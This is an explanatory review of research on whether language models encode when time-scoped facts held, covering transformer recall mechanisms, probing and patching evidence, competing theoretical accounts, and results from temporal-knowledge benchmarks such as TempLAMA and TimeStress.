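# Do language models internally represent the time period in which a fact held?

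## What it means for a model to know when a fact held

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, from which it picks up many facts. Given "The capital of France is", for example, it continues with "Paris". But many facts hold only for a while. Heads of government leave office, companies change owners and footballers change clubs, and the training text mixes old and new reports, often undated. Whether models learn the right temporal scope for a fact, meaning the period in which it held, became an explicit research question with *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021).

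The correct way to complete "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year. If the sentence begins with "In 2010", the answer is Real Madrid, and if it begins with "In 2020", the answer is Juventus. This example comes from *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026). A temporal anchor is the expression that specifies the time, such as "In 2010".

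A time-scoped fact has five parts: a subject, a relation, an object, a start and an end. Two examples are (Cristiano Ronaldo, played for, Real Madrid, July 2009, July 2018) and (Cristiano Ronaldo, played for, Juventus, July 2018, August 2021). The interval between start and end is the fact's validity period. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) use this form and classify a date as correct for a fact if it falls wholly inside the validity period, incorrect if wholly outside, and transitional if it straddles a boundary. "In 2018" is transitional for both facts because Ronaldo changed clubs that July.

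Real careers are more complicated than the definition suggests. Ronaldo had two separate spells at Manchester United, which makes two time-scoped facts with the same subject, relation and object. He also played for Portugal throughout, so he had two teams at once. Researchers tend to exclude such cases. Ammar Khodja and colleagues drop facts that held in two separate periods, and Niwa and colleagues keep only years with one right answer. Much of the evidence therefore concerns simpler facts than the ones people ask about.

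A model could also answer correctly for every year without storing a start or an end. It might associate "2010" with Real Madrid, separately associate "2011" with Real Madrid, and so on. We can't tell from correct answers alone whether a model stores separate associations like these or something more like an interval.

### Four kinds of time

Four different dates bear on a question about Ronaldo's club, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

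| Time | What it dates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity period | The state of affairs | Ronaldo at Juventus, July 2018 to August 2021 |
| Date of the text | The document that reports it | A 2024 magazine profile looking back on his Juventus years |
| Training cutoff | The point after which the training data contains little or nothing | December 2019, say |
| The user's present | The moment of the question | March 2022, say |

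The date of a text approximates the validity period fairly well when the text is news, because news mostly describes what is happening as the reporter writes. Dhingra and colleagues use a single timestamp to mean either the time of writing or a time when the statement holds. Obituaries, histories and encyclopedia articles describe earlier periods, so their dates are a poor guide to when their facts held. If the 2024 profile carried only its publication date, a model that treated that date as the time of the events would conclude that Ronaldo was playing for Juventus three years after he left.

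Once a model is in use, the time between its training cutoff and the user's present grows every day. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to define when a fact has drifted. If *a*(*q*, *t*) is the recorded answer to question *q* at time *t*, the fact has drifted for a given model when *a*(*q*, cutoff) ≠ *a*(*q*, now), where "now" is the date of the database the paper checks against. With the dates in the table, Ronaldo's club has drifted, because the answer was Juventus at the cutoff and Manchester United in March 2022. It counts as drifted whether or not the model ever learned about Juventus. Because the label depends on the cutoff, the same fact can have drifted for one model and not for another.

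Whether something "is true now" depends on two ingredients. The fact must have started, it must not have ended, and both conditions refer to a present moment:

start ≤ now < end

A model can know a fact's validity period without knowing the current date, or the reverse. It might have exact dates for all of Ronaldo's clubs and still give an outdated answer because it takes the year to be 2019. If an operator writes today's date into the instructions that precede the user's question, the model learns the current date but not when Ronaldo left Juventus.

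In this case the model could not have learned the end date from its training data, because the transfer happened after the cutoff. At most, it could estimate how long such arrangements last. Dhingra and colleagues contrast the capital of Alaska, which will very probably be the same in twenty years, with the state's governor at that time, whom almost nobody could predict. Facts like who is governor are called mutable facts, and a model's answers about them should become less confident as more time passes after the cutoff. A model also may not have a single sense of the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) find that the year implied by a model's verb tenses and the year it states when asked depend on different mechanisms.

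### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the experiments on dated facts intervene in specific parts of them.

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A year can take up more than one token. For example, the OLMo 2 models, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, split "2002" into "200" and "2". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 28 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

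Each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives. If *x* is the hidden state of token *i*, then at layer *ℓ*

*x*(*i*, *ℓ*) = *x*(*i*, *ℓ*−1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens. Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel, and each head computes a weight for every token it may draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token. In these models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so word order matters a good deal for dated facts. In the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the hidden state at "Ronaldo" can include information about the year, but it could not if the year came after the name.

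The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update works on each token separately and moves no information between positions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, says that, roughly, attention routes and combines information, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. Because every layer adds to a running sum, researchers can remove or replace one contribution and see how the rest of the computation changes.

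After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The last token of the Ronaldo prompt is "for", so any information about the year, the player and the relation must reach that position before it can affect the answer.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give an influential account of how this machinery produces a fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-J completed correctly, and about as many for the older GPT-2, and interfered with each model's computation at chosen points. Their example prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", and the answer is "Apple".

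The early layers add information about the subject, and by the middle and upper layers the hidden state at the subject's last token encodes many things about it. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting the state into its fifty highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and counting how many appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, which was close to half. In GPT-2, switching off a run of early MLP layers reduced this share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

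Information about the relation then passes to the last position. Researchers showed this with attention knockout, which prevents the last token from drawing on chosen earlier tokens. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the subject at somewhat later layers lowered it by up to 60%. The last position extracts the answer at these later layers, mostly through attention. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the eventual answer ranked first among all tokens in at least one layer's attention update. The same answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so extraction involves selection.

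A known weakness of knockout is that blocking a link at one layer does not stop information that crossed at an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked the link across several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J).

This account assumes that the subject and relation determine a single object. Beats Music fits that assumption only loosely, since Apple did not own it until 2014. The assumption fails for Ronaldo. His enriched hidden state presumably favours Real Madrid, Juventus and Manchester United all at once, "played for" fits all three, and none of the three stages provides a way for the year to select one. Niwa and colleagues start from this gap and trace two routes by which an anchor acts, one through the subject's hidden state and one directly to the last position.

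### Four grades of evidence

"The model knows when Ronaldo played for Juventus" can mean several things, and some are much harder to establish than others:

1. The model gives the correct answer for the date in the prompt.
2. A probe can read the temporal information from the model's hidden states.
3. Altering that information changes the answer.
4. The model normally relies on that information when it answers.

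Correct answers are the easiest evidence to collect, but they reveal the least about a model's internal representations. A model that answers "Real Madrid" to every question about Ronaldo's club is right for nine years of his career, even if it doesn't represent dates. Niwa and colleagues guard against this by keeping only cases where the model is right for at least two years with different answers. The hidden states must then differ between those years, because the output depends on nothing else. But the difference may be encoded in too complex a way for a simple probe to detect, and it may represent only the name of the club.

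A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from a hidden state *h*. A linear probe computes *Wh* + *b*, and researchers fit *W* and *b* on labelled examples without changing the model. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain information that predicts the property, though it may not be the information the researcher had in mind. For example, a probe trained to spot expired facts might rely only on the year in the question. A large enough probe can also fit noise, so Barez and colleagues advise using simple probes and a comparison with randomly assigned labels.

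A model may not use information that it contains. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's success need not reflect anything the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore suggests using probes only to generate hypotheses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates the problem in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens for the objects, yet replacing those tokens' hidden states no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states flipped the answer even though probes recovered little from them. The four grades therefore do not form a strict hierarchy, and a failed probe does not show that the information is missing or unused.

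To find out whether information affects the answer, researchers change it. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. One could run the Ronaldo prompt with 2010 and again with 2020, copy the state at "Ronaldo" from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer moves from Juventus towards Real Madrid. Let *D* be the logit of Real Madrid minus the logit of Juventus. The usual measure is

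recovery = (*D* patched − *D* 2020) / (*D* 2010 − *D* 2020)

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full preference of the 2010 run. Since the two prompts differ only in the year, any effect must come from something in the copied state that depends on the year.

A patch can change the answer without showing how the model normally reaches it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching only part of a hidden state can act through a dormant pathway. Suppose one component of the state, *u*, varies with the year but has no effect on later computation. Another component, *v*, would affect the answer but never varies. The state then differs between the two Ronaldo prompts by some amount *δ* along *u* alone. Patching along the direction midway between *u* and *v* shifts the state by *δ*/2 along each. The shift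 in *v* changes the answer, so the chosen direction appears to be the model's record of the year, although neither component carries the year to the output in an ordinary run. Copying the whole state would not create this false impression, because *v* is the same in both runs.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds such effects outside contrived examples, in unmodified models on natural tasks, when researchers learn the patched direction from data. It also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues that the effects can still be meaningful. Other things being equal, a result from patching whole hidden states deserves more trust than one from patching a learned direction.

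The best evidence that a model normally relies on some part of its computation comes from removing that part during an otherwise ordinary run. Attention knockout removes a link between tokens, and ablation removes a component or a direction. If the answers get worse, and removing random components of the same size does much less harm, the model was probably relying on the part removed. An unchanged answer does not prove that the model had no use for that part because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the same information may exist in several places. Imprecise removal can also damage unrelated information, making the answers worse even if the model did not rely on the part targeted.

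In Elbadry and colleagues' study of outdated facts, reading the models' hidden states and intervening on them gave very different results. A probe separates facts that have changed from facts that haven't with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The researchers also built a second direction from the average difference between the hidden states behind outdated answers and those behind correct ones. Adding it to the hidden states of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, lowered the logit of the outdated office-holder by 3.50 and barely changed that of the current one. Removing it changed none of 300 answers in Llama 2 and fewer than a tenth in two other models. The researchers conclude that the models do not rely on this direction, but transformers have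 so much redundancy that it seems safer to say the removal test found no sign of reliance. The direction is also nearly perpendicular to the probe's, so neither adding nor removing it settles whether the models use what the probe detects.

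## Three answers and the reasons for each

Researchers have given three broad answers to the question of whether language models represent when facts held. The first is that a model stores associations without dates. The second is that it represents when facts held because doing so helps it predict text. The third is that it holds several pieces of temporal information that never combine into one judgement. Most researchers who support one of these answers defend only part of it.

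### Undated associations

Dhingra and colleagues start from the training text, which might contain both "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers", each true when someone wrote it. Standard training generally ignores publication dates, so the model is trained on the same beginning with two different endings. The safest prediction spreads probability over both teams, which leaves the model with low confidence in each correct answer. Dhingra and colleagues call this averaging.

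The average may be weighted towards recent years, because people revise old web pages and publish more each year. A model may therefore fail to memorise facts that held only in years with few documents. Dhingra and colleagues report signs of both problems on TempLAMA, their set of fill-in-the-blank questions about dated facts. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that merging text from all periods makes it hard for more recent models to distinguish what was true from what is true or will be.

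Developers also usually shuffle the training documents. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether models distinguish changeable facts from permanent ones, points out that the form of the sentences then doesn't show whether facts succeed one another or hold at the same time. For example, one sentence has the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon playing for Juventus and another has him playing for Paris Saint-Germain, just as one has France bordering Germany and another has it bordering Spain. Buffon played for the two clubs at different times, while France borders both countries at once. If models store only undated associations, they represent Buffon's clubs in much the same way as France's neighbours.

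The weak point in this argument is that plenty of text contains dates. Training may discard the publication date, but it keeps phrases like "In 2010" and "the 2012 season" in the text itself. So the argument depends on how much a model gains by using those dates.

### When training rewards attention to the year

Zhao and Zhu (2026) derive the gain exactly in *Specialists Learn Faster*. Each record in their analysis has an identity *I* (a person and an attribute, such as Ronaldo's club), a year *Y* and a value *V* (such as Real Madrid). The loss on a record, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the correct value. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, and a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit.

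A model that ignores the year must make the same prediction *r*(*V* | *I*) for every record of a given fact. Its average loss is

loss without the year = H(*V* | *I*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *r*)

The entropy H(*V* | *I*) is the uncertainty about the value that remains once we know which fact is in question. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual frequencies *Q* and the model's predictions *r*. It is never negative and is zero when the predictions match the frequencies. The best predictor that ignores the year therefore predicts each of the fact's values in proportion to how often it appears, which is the averaging that Dhingra and colleagues describe. This averaging needn't reflect a failure of learning, since no predictor that ignores the year can do better.

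The same reasoning gives a minimum loss of H(*V* | *I*, *Y*) for a predictor that uses the year. Subtracting one minimum from the other gives the most that a model can save by using it:

saving = H(*V* | *I*) − H(*V* | *I*, *Y*) = MI(*V*; *Y* | *I*)

The last term is the conditional mutual information between value and year, which measures how much knowing the year reduces our uncertainty about the value when we already know the fact's identity.

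Take a footballer with ten yearly records, six at club A and then four at club B. The best prediction without the year gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, at a cost of

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits per record

Given the year, specifying the club takes 0 bits, because the player has only one club each year. Knowing the year therefore saves the full 0.971 bits. It would save nothing for the player's birthplace, which never changes.

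Now suppose only half the records have dates, three from the years at A and two from the years at B. The model can do no better than predict the mixture on the undated half, so the average saving falls to about 0.49 bits. Training still favors using the year, but less strongly.

The year also helps less in predicting the club when the records arrive in chronological order. Of the eight possible runs of three consecutive years, six contain a single club, so a model could do just as well by repeating the last club it saw. The year helps only in the two runs that span the transfer. In the artificial biographies that Zhao and Zhu generated for their training experiments, knowing the year saved at most 0.01 bits per record within a chronological stretch and 0.69 within a shuffled one.

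Reordering the records doesn't change how much the year helps prediction over the whole collection. But a model learns in small steps, each from a small batch of text, and when the records are in chronological order, the year helps little at any one step. Shuffling therefore makes the year more useful when the text has dates, but it hides the order of events when the text has none.

The formula has two limits that leave room for disagreement. One is that the year helps only when it adds information that the surrounding words don't supply. A report of Ronaldo scoring for the home side at the Bernabéu, Real Madrid's stadium, identifies the club without any date. If *C* stands for such context, the saving becomes MI(*V*; *Y* | *I*, *C*), which may be close to zero. Ordinary prose contains many such clues, so the year probably helps less there than in the example.

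The formula is also limited because it measures an incentive, not how the model stores the information. A list of ten separate year-and-club pairs would save exactly as much as a start date and an end date.

### Facts placed in time

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) offers a reason to expect something more orderly than a list. It contrasts two hypotheses about what models learn. A model might collect a huge number of correlations, or compressing its training data might lead it to a compact model of the process that produced the data. In the footballer example, one transfer date could replace ten pairs. A timeline shared by millions of careers would presumably save much more space.

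They also argue that because a transformer forms its hidden state at "Ronaldo" before it reads the rest of the question, training favours a state that is useful for any question that might come next, including questions about dates.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture, but don't claim to have shown, that representations of time belong to a broader model of the world that the network uses for prediction. They study facts such as the year a historical figure died or a film came out, where each name has one fixed date. Time-scoped facts are more complex because a validity period has a start and an end, and a name alone doesn't determine it. So one could accept the argument for Ronaldo's year of birth and still doubt it for his time at Juventus.

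There is a mathematical case for expecting at least the years themselves to fall into order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analyse word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word a single vector based on which words appear near it. Let *x*(*i*) be the date that word *i* names, and suppose that the chance of two years appearing together depends only on the gap between them:

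P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) *C*(|*x*(*i*) − *x*(*j*)|)

Here *C* is a function of the gap, and in real text it falls off roughly exponentially. Karkada and colleagues prove that the vectors for the years then lie along a smooth curve, from which a linear probe can recover the date. They also explain that such patterns survive when researchers disturb the counts, for example by deleting every sentence that contains two month names, because many other words also vary with the time of year. By the same logic, "telegraph" and "smartphone" carry some information about the year.

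This result gives only limited support to the case for a timeline. Ordinary text pushes a model towards representing years in order, but that order comes from word counts alone and appears in models too simple to represent when a player joined or left a club.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) argue directly from facts that held at particular times. They reason that if a model names the right team when the prompt begins "In 1999", its parameters must contain links that depend on time. They add that these links don't depend only on the digits of a year, because the attention heads that respond to "In 2004" also respond to a phrase identifying the year by the Athens Olympics.

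Niwa and colleagues describe recalling such facts as selecting among competing objects. A model that names the right club for both 2010 and 2020 must use the year to select it, which an undated association would not allow. The model may merely link the token "2010" to Real Madrid, but an association that includes the year is not undated.

Fierro and colleagues argue that when a model gets dated questions wrong, its hidden states may still contain temporal information that prompting missed. Their probes distinguish changeable facts from permanent ones, even when the permanent facts have several right answers, such as a country's neighbours. Models therefore seem to learn this distinction despite the shuffled text that appeared to hide it, and Fierro and colleagues leave open how. This doesn't show that models represent when a particular fact held, since a model could register that footballers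 change clubs without registering when Buffon did.

### Disconnected pieces

The third answer is that models contain a good deal of temporal information, but that this information doesn't form a single judgement. The main reason for thinking so is that models learn different pieces of it at different stages of training.

Van Adrichem and colleagues make this case for the current year. During pre-training, the long first stage on general text, a model processes huge numbers of sentences that pair earlier years with "was" and later ones with "will". From these it learns an associative current year, the year at which its verbs switch from past to present or future tense. It learns a reliable declarative current year, the one it outputs when asked, only in post-training, when developers train it on examples of instructions and responses. Little in either stage would make the two years agree.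 Van Adrichem and colleagues tried prompting, further training and direct edits to the model's weights, but found no method that reliably changed both years together.

It is also unclear why pre-training would produce a single representation of the present. "The current president" in an article from 2012 means the president in 2012, and the same words in an article from 2019 may mean someone else. To predict such text well, a model has to infer when each document was written. A user who asks a question after the training cutoff is writing later than any of those documents.

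Elbadry and colleagues support the third answer for a different question, whether a fact has changed since the cutoff. The direction their probe uses to detect drifted facts is almost perpendicular to the directions that predict whether an answer is correct and whether the model is uncertain. They propose that a model compares competing office-holders during recall and keeps the result in its hidden states, but doesn't use it to produce the answer. A model could then hold a usable signal that a fact has changed and still name a former prime minister with complete confidence. The claim that the model doesn't use the result is the more speculative part, because their removal test targeted a different direction from the probe's.

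Zhao and Zhu's formula suggests why a model might not use such a warning. The saving depends on the records in the training data, and few or none come from after the cutoff. Pre-training therefore does almost nothing to directly teach a model to withhold an answer that was correct at the cutoff. Developers could teach this in post-training, but only if they included suitable examples.

Those who think models place facts in time can reasonably reply that training rewards comparing the date a fact stopped being true with the date of the document. For example, if a 2023 article calls Ronaldo "the former Juventus forward", knowing when the article appeared and when he left the club helps a model predict the word "former". Whether the same comparison works with the user's current date is still an open question.

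### Where the answers part

The three answers lead to different expectations on five points:

| Point | Undated associations | Facts placed in time | Disconnected pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do hidden states encode dates? | Only as a by-product of word statistics | Yes, in an ordered form that the model uses | Yes, but the model may not use all of it |
| Does a temporal anchor select the right fact? | Weakly, with the most frequent answer tending to win | Yes, for facts the model has learned well | Often, when the prompt states the year |
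| Is there one "now"? | No reason to expect one | A shared timeline would make one natural | No, there are several with different origins |
| Does the model register that a fact may have expired? | No | Yes, if it can compare the end date with a "now" | Yes, but with little effect on the answer |
| What in training is responsible? | Missing dates, so adding them should help | The reward for predicting text that contains dates | Separate stages that teach separate things |

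Finding dates in hidden states would do little to decide between the three answers, because word statistics alone can put years in order. Stronger evidence would be that changing only the anchor reliably changes the model's answer to the right one, and that the change passes through a part of the model that represents the time. Evidence about "now" and about expiry bears mostly on whether the pieces combine. Different answers may also be right for different facts. A model might have accurate dates for Ronaldo's clubs but only undated associations for a reserve goalkeeper in the second division.

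## What models get right and wrong when asked about dated facts

Many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) do something like changing the date in a question and checking the answer, but most of them mix three abilities. The first is recalling a fact for a stated date, as in completing "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The second is reasoning over dates given in the prompt, such as working out which move came first when told that Ronaldo joined Real Madrid in 2009 and Juventus in 2018. The third is judging which answer is current, as when someone asks where Ronaldo plays without giving a date.

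Recall and judgements about the present depend on facts the model stored during training, but reasoning over supplied dates doesn't, since a model could do it just as well for invented footballers. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows this difference using changing facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, put two events in the right order 94% of the time when the prompt gave their dates, but was right only 26% of the time when asked who held a post or which team someone played for on a given date.

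Three other sets of tests are relevant here. TimeStress comes from Ammar Khodja and colleagues, whose definition of a correct date appeared earlier. TimeShift comes from *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* by Herel, Jirak and colleagues (2024). Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) designed eight tests in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*.

| Test | What the model has to do | Main ability |
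|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA | Name the object for a given year | Recall |
| TimeStress | Give an answer more probability under a correct date than under an incorrect one | Recall |
| TimeShift | Pick the year, month and day of a news event | Recall |
| Wallat and colleagues' tests | Answer reworded questions, date events and order them | Recall, with some reasoning |
| EvolveBench, past dates | Name who held a post on a certain date | Recall |
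| EvolveBench, ordering | Compare two dates in the prompt | Reasoning |
| EvolveBench, elapsed time | Add a number of days to a date, then name the office-holder | Reasoning and recall |
| EvolveBench, outdated text | Give the latest answer despite a paragraph containing an old one | Judging what is current |

Only the last row concerns current facts, and even its question states the date. Test of Time, another well-known benchmark, is mostly a reasoning benchmark, since Herel and colleagues describe it as exploring how events relate rather than testing precise recall.

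### TempLAMA and the first measurements

Dhingra and colleagues built TempLAMA from Wikidata, a database that records many facts with start and end dates. They selected facts from a November 2020 copy that started or ended after 2010, and looked for subjects whose object had changed. They chose nine relations and wrote one template for each, such as "Subject works for" followed by a blank. They wrote one question for each year a fact held, always in the same words, so "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" appears with different answers for 2012 and 2019. If someone had two employers at once, either counted as right. This gave 50,310 questions covering 2010 to 2020.

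Each question's year is a separate label, so researchers can choose whether to show it to a model. Dhingra and colleagues used this to compare two ways of further training T5, a Google model, on news from 2010 to 2018. The version they mainly used had about 740 million parameters. In one setup, they trained a separate model on each year's news and sent each question to the model for its year. In the other, they trained a single model on all nine years mixed together, with no dates.

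The single-year models and the mixed-year model had almost the same overall scores, 28.5 and 28.1, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. Training with the year as a prefix raised the mixed-year model's score slightly, to 29.6. The mixed-year model did better than the single-year models on answers that stayed true for a long time, but worse on answers that lasted less than five years. The single-year models' scores also dropped quickly on questions about years other than the one they were trained on, especially later years.

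This is good evidence for the averaging that Dhingra and colleagues predicted, because when the mixed-year model was wrong, it often named whichever answer had been more prominent during the training period. But it doesn't show much about whether models can use dates, since the mixed-year model was never given one. Later benchmarks test this more fairly by putting the date in the prompt, and they use much larger models than T5.

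### Right on most comparisons, consistent on few facts

TimeStress contains 2,003 Wikidata facts covering 86 relations. Ammar Khodja and colleagues chose well-known facts that lasted more than three years and ended before 2021, so that every model in the study had a chance to learn them. Each fact has on average about 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates at each of three levels of precision (year, month and exact day). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions. A typical item is "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", which the researchers compare with the same question and answer for 1998.

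A model wins a comparison if

P(answer | question, correct date) > P(answer | question, incorrect date)

The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, and 50% is chance. It shows whether the date moves the probability in the right direction, but not which answer the model would give. For example, a model could give Real Madrid a probability of 5% for 2010 and 2% for 2020, and so win the comparison, while ranking another club first in both years.

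The researchers tested nine open models with 450 million to 70 billion parameters, each in base (before post-training) and instruction-tuned (after it) versions, 18 in all. The five most consistent models had win rates of 78 to 87%, and even the smallest beat the 50% expected by chance. A model with only undated associations would stay near 50%, because the date would make no systematic difference. The strict view that models have only undated associations is therefore wrong for well-known facts.

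The researchers also counted the facts on which a model won every single comparison. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, did best in its instruction-tuned version, with a perfect record on 11% of facts, or 17% if we count only comparisons between years. Most of the others managed no more than 3%. (An early version of the paper put the best figure at 6%, and some summaries may still repeat it.)

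These numbers look contradictory, but the arithmetic is simple. With 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, there are 11 × 74 = 814 possible comparisons at one level of precision. Suppose a model makes one mistake: it gives the answer more probability under a single incorrect date than under any of the correct ones. It then loses 11 comparisons out of 814. Its win rate is 98.6%, and the fact still counts as a failure. To put it another way, if the comparisons were independent, a model with a 99.9% chance of winning each one would have a perfect record on only

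0.999⁸¹⁴ ≈ 44%

of facts. They aren't independent, because many comparisons share a date, but the example shows how harsh the standard is. The 11% figure doesn't mean that the best model is wrong about when the other 89% of facts held.

It matters more where the mistakes fall. A model that is a year out about a transfer has a slightly wrong validity period. A model that places the transfer in the wrong century has a different problem. Ammar Khodja and colleagues measure how far a date lies from the validity period with

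α = (midpoint of the date − midpoint of the validity period) / length of the validity period

Correct dates have an α between −0.5 and 0.5. The midpoint of Ronaldo's nine years at Real Madrid is January 2014, so the year 2005 has an α of about −0.94.

Averaged over all facts and models, the probability of the answer is highest during the period when the fact held and falls gradually on either side. The years in which a fact began or ended also get more probability than incorrect years. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest that this is because people write most about a job or a marriage when it starts and when it ends.

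But some wrong dates are very far from the correct period. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took the facts on which a model got at least 95% of its comparisons between years right, and examined the incorrect dates that beat a correct one. Of these, 19% were at least one length of the validity period from its midpoint, and 6% were at least three lengths away. For Ronaldo at Real Madrid, three lengths means 1986 or earlier, when he was a baby or not yet born. They argue that a person who knew the validity period would never make such an error.

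I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because the comparison includes questions with no right answer. TimeStress pairs the actor Pierce Brosnan's marriage to Cassandra Harris, which lasted from 1980 to 1991, with the year 1954, when he was a small child. Hardly any text discusses who Brosnan's wife was in 1954. A model that must answer with a name may reasonably rank Harris near the top, since no other name fits 1954 better.

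This conjecture would also explain why both win rates and perfect records increased with the number of different objects a subject has had. That result puzzled the researchers, because averaging should make a model do worse when there are more answers to confuse. For a player who has had eight clubs, an incorrect date usually points to one of the others and draws probability away from the answer being tested, which doesn't happen for a person who has had one spouse. Fame is another possible explanation, because subjects with many recorded objects may also be the ones people write about most.

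The results on date precision cast more doubt on the idea of a stored interval. If a fact held throughout 2011, it held on 20 December 2011, and a model that stored the fact's start and end dates should handle both equally well. One of the five best models had a perfect record on some facts when asked about years, but on only 58% of those facts when asked about exact days. Across all pairs of precision levels, a perfect record at one level failed to carry over to the other 28% of the time. Explaining how years, months and days relate barely helped.

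Part of this must be luck, however, because facts selected for perfect scores on one test will include some lucky ones and so score lower on a similar test. Consistency also became nearly complete for dates far from the validity period, which suggests that many failures come from vague boundaries. Of the 384 facts that at least one of the five models handled perfectly, all five handled only 34 perfectly. If the models had a common core of facts with securely stored periods, they would have overlapped more.

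### When the wording changes

TimeStress keeps the question fixed and varies the date, while Wallat and colleagues vary much more. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Test | Change or task | Result across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Move the year from the end of the question to the start | 1 to 5% higher score |
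| Relative date | Replace "in 1954" with "69 years ago" | 28 to 50% of correct answers lost |
| Removal | Delete the year | 40 to 49% of correct answers lost |
| Year shift | Make the year wrong by ten | Original answer 44 to 70% less frequent |
| Reversal | Ask when something happened instead of what happened | 47 to 68% of correct answers lost |
| Fact checking | Label a dated claim true, false or contradictory | 31 to 53% right |
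| Dating | Give the date of a historical event | 53 to 77% right on the year, 13 to 56% on the day |
| Ordering | Say whether one event preceded another | GPT-4 rises from 54% (same year) to 87% (a century apart) |

The first four tests use obscure questions from the *New York Times* archives, such as what an official aid bill from Ankara in 1997 was for. Even when the questions were unchanged, the models answered only 26 to 43% correctly.

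More than half of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers deleted the year. The rest of the sentence was enough to answer those questions, as in the earlier example of a goal at the Bernabéu, so getting them right is weak evidence of temporal knowledge. In all six models, a wrong year reduced the number of original answers more than a missing year did. GPT-4, for example, lost 47% of its correct answers without the year, and gave the original answer 69% less often when the year was wrong. A model that ignored the year would have shown no such difference. The effect of how far the year was moved is harder to interpret, because the paper reports almost exactly the same scores for a shift of one year as for a shift of ten.

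Individual models can still ignore the year on particular questions. Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, another small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992. It correctly answered Nawaz Sharif, but gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. The model gave the most frequent answer regardless of the year, as expected under the undated view.

Reversing a question, so that it gives the fact and asks for the date, is the test that bears most directly on how a model stores a period. GPT-4 answered 31% of the forward questions correctly, but only 17% correctly in both directions. If the model had one record containing the fact and its dates, one might expect both questions to draw on it. The model may instead link "2008" and a physicist's name to the Nobel Prize without linking the name and the prize to 2008. But the reverse question can also be harder, since naming George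 W. Bush as president in 2005 takes less knowledge than saying that his presidency ran from 2001 to 2009.

Several models barely beat chance at putting events in order, even though they could date many events. I would put little weight on this as evidence against a timeline, because three of the six models have identical scores for events one, ten and a hundred years apart, which is more likely to be an error in the table than a fact about the models. GPT-4's scores rise steadily with the distance between events, as one would expect if the model had approximate dates.

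Herel and colleagues instead give a model an event and ask for its date. They collected more than 8,000 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Their TimeShift test puts different dates in front of each headline ("It is 13 April, 2022.") and takes the version with the highest probability as the model's answer. It tests the year first, then the month if the year was right, then the day if the month was right.

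The base version of Gemma 2 27B did best, choosing the right year for 55% of events, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven years. When it got the year right, it got the month right 42% of the time, and when it got both right, it got the day right 9% of the time. It therefore gave the exact date for about 2% of events. Base models beat their instruction-tuned versions in every family, by 11 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B. Herel and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning dilutes memory for specific dates.

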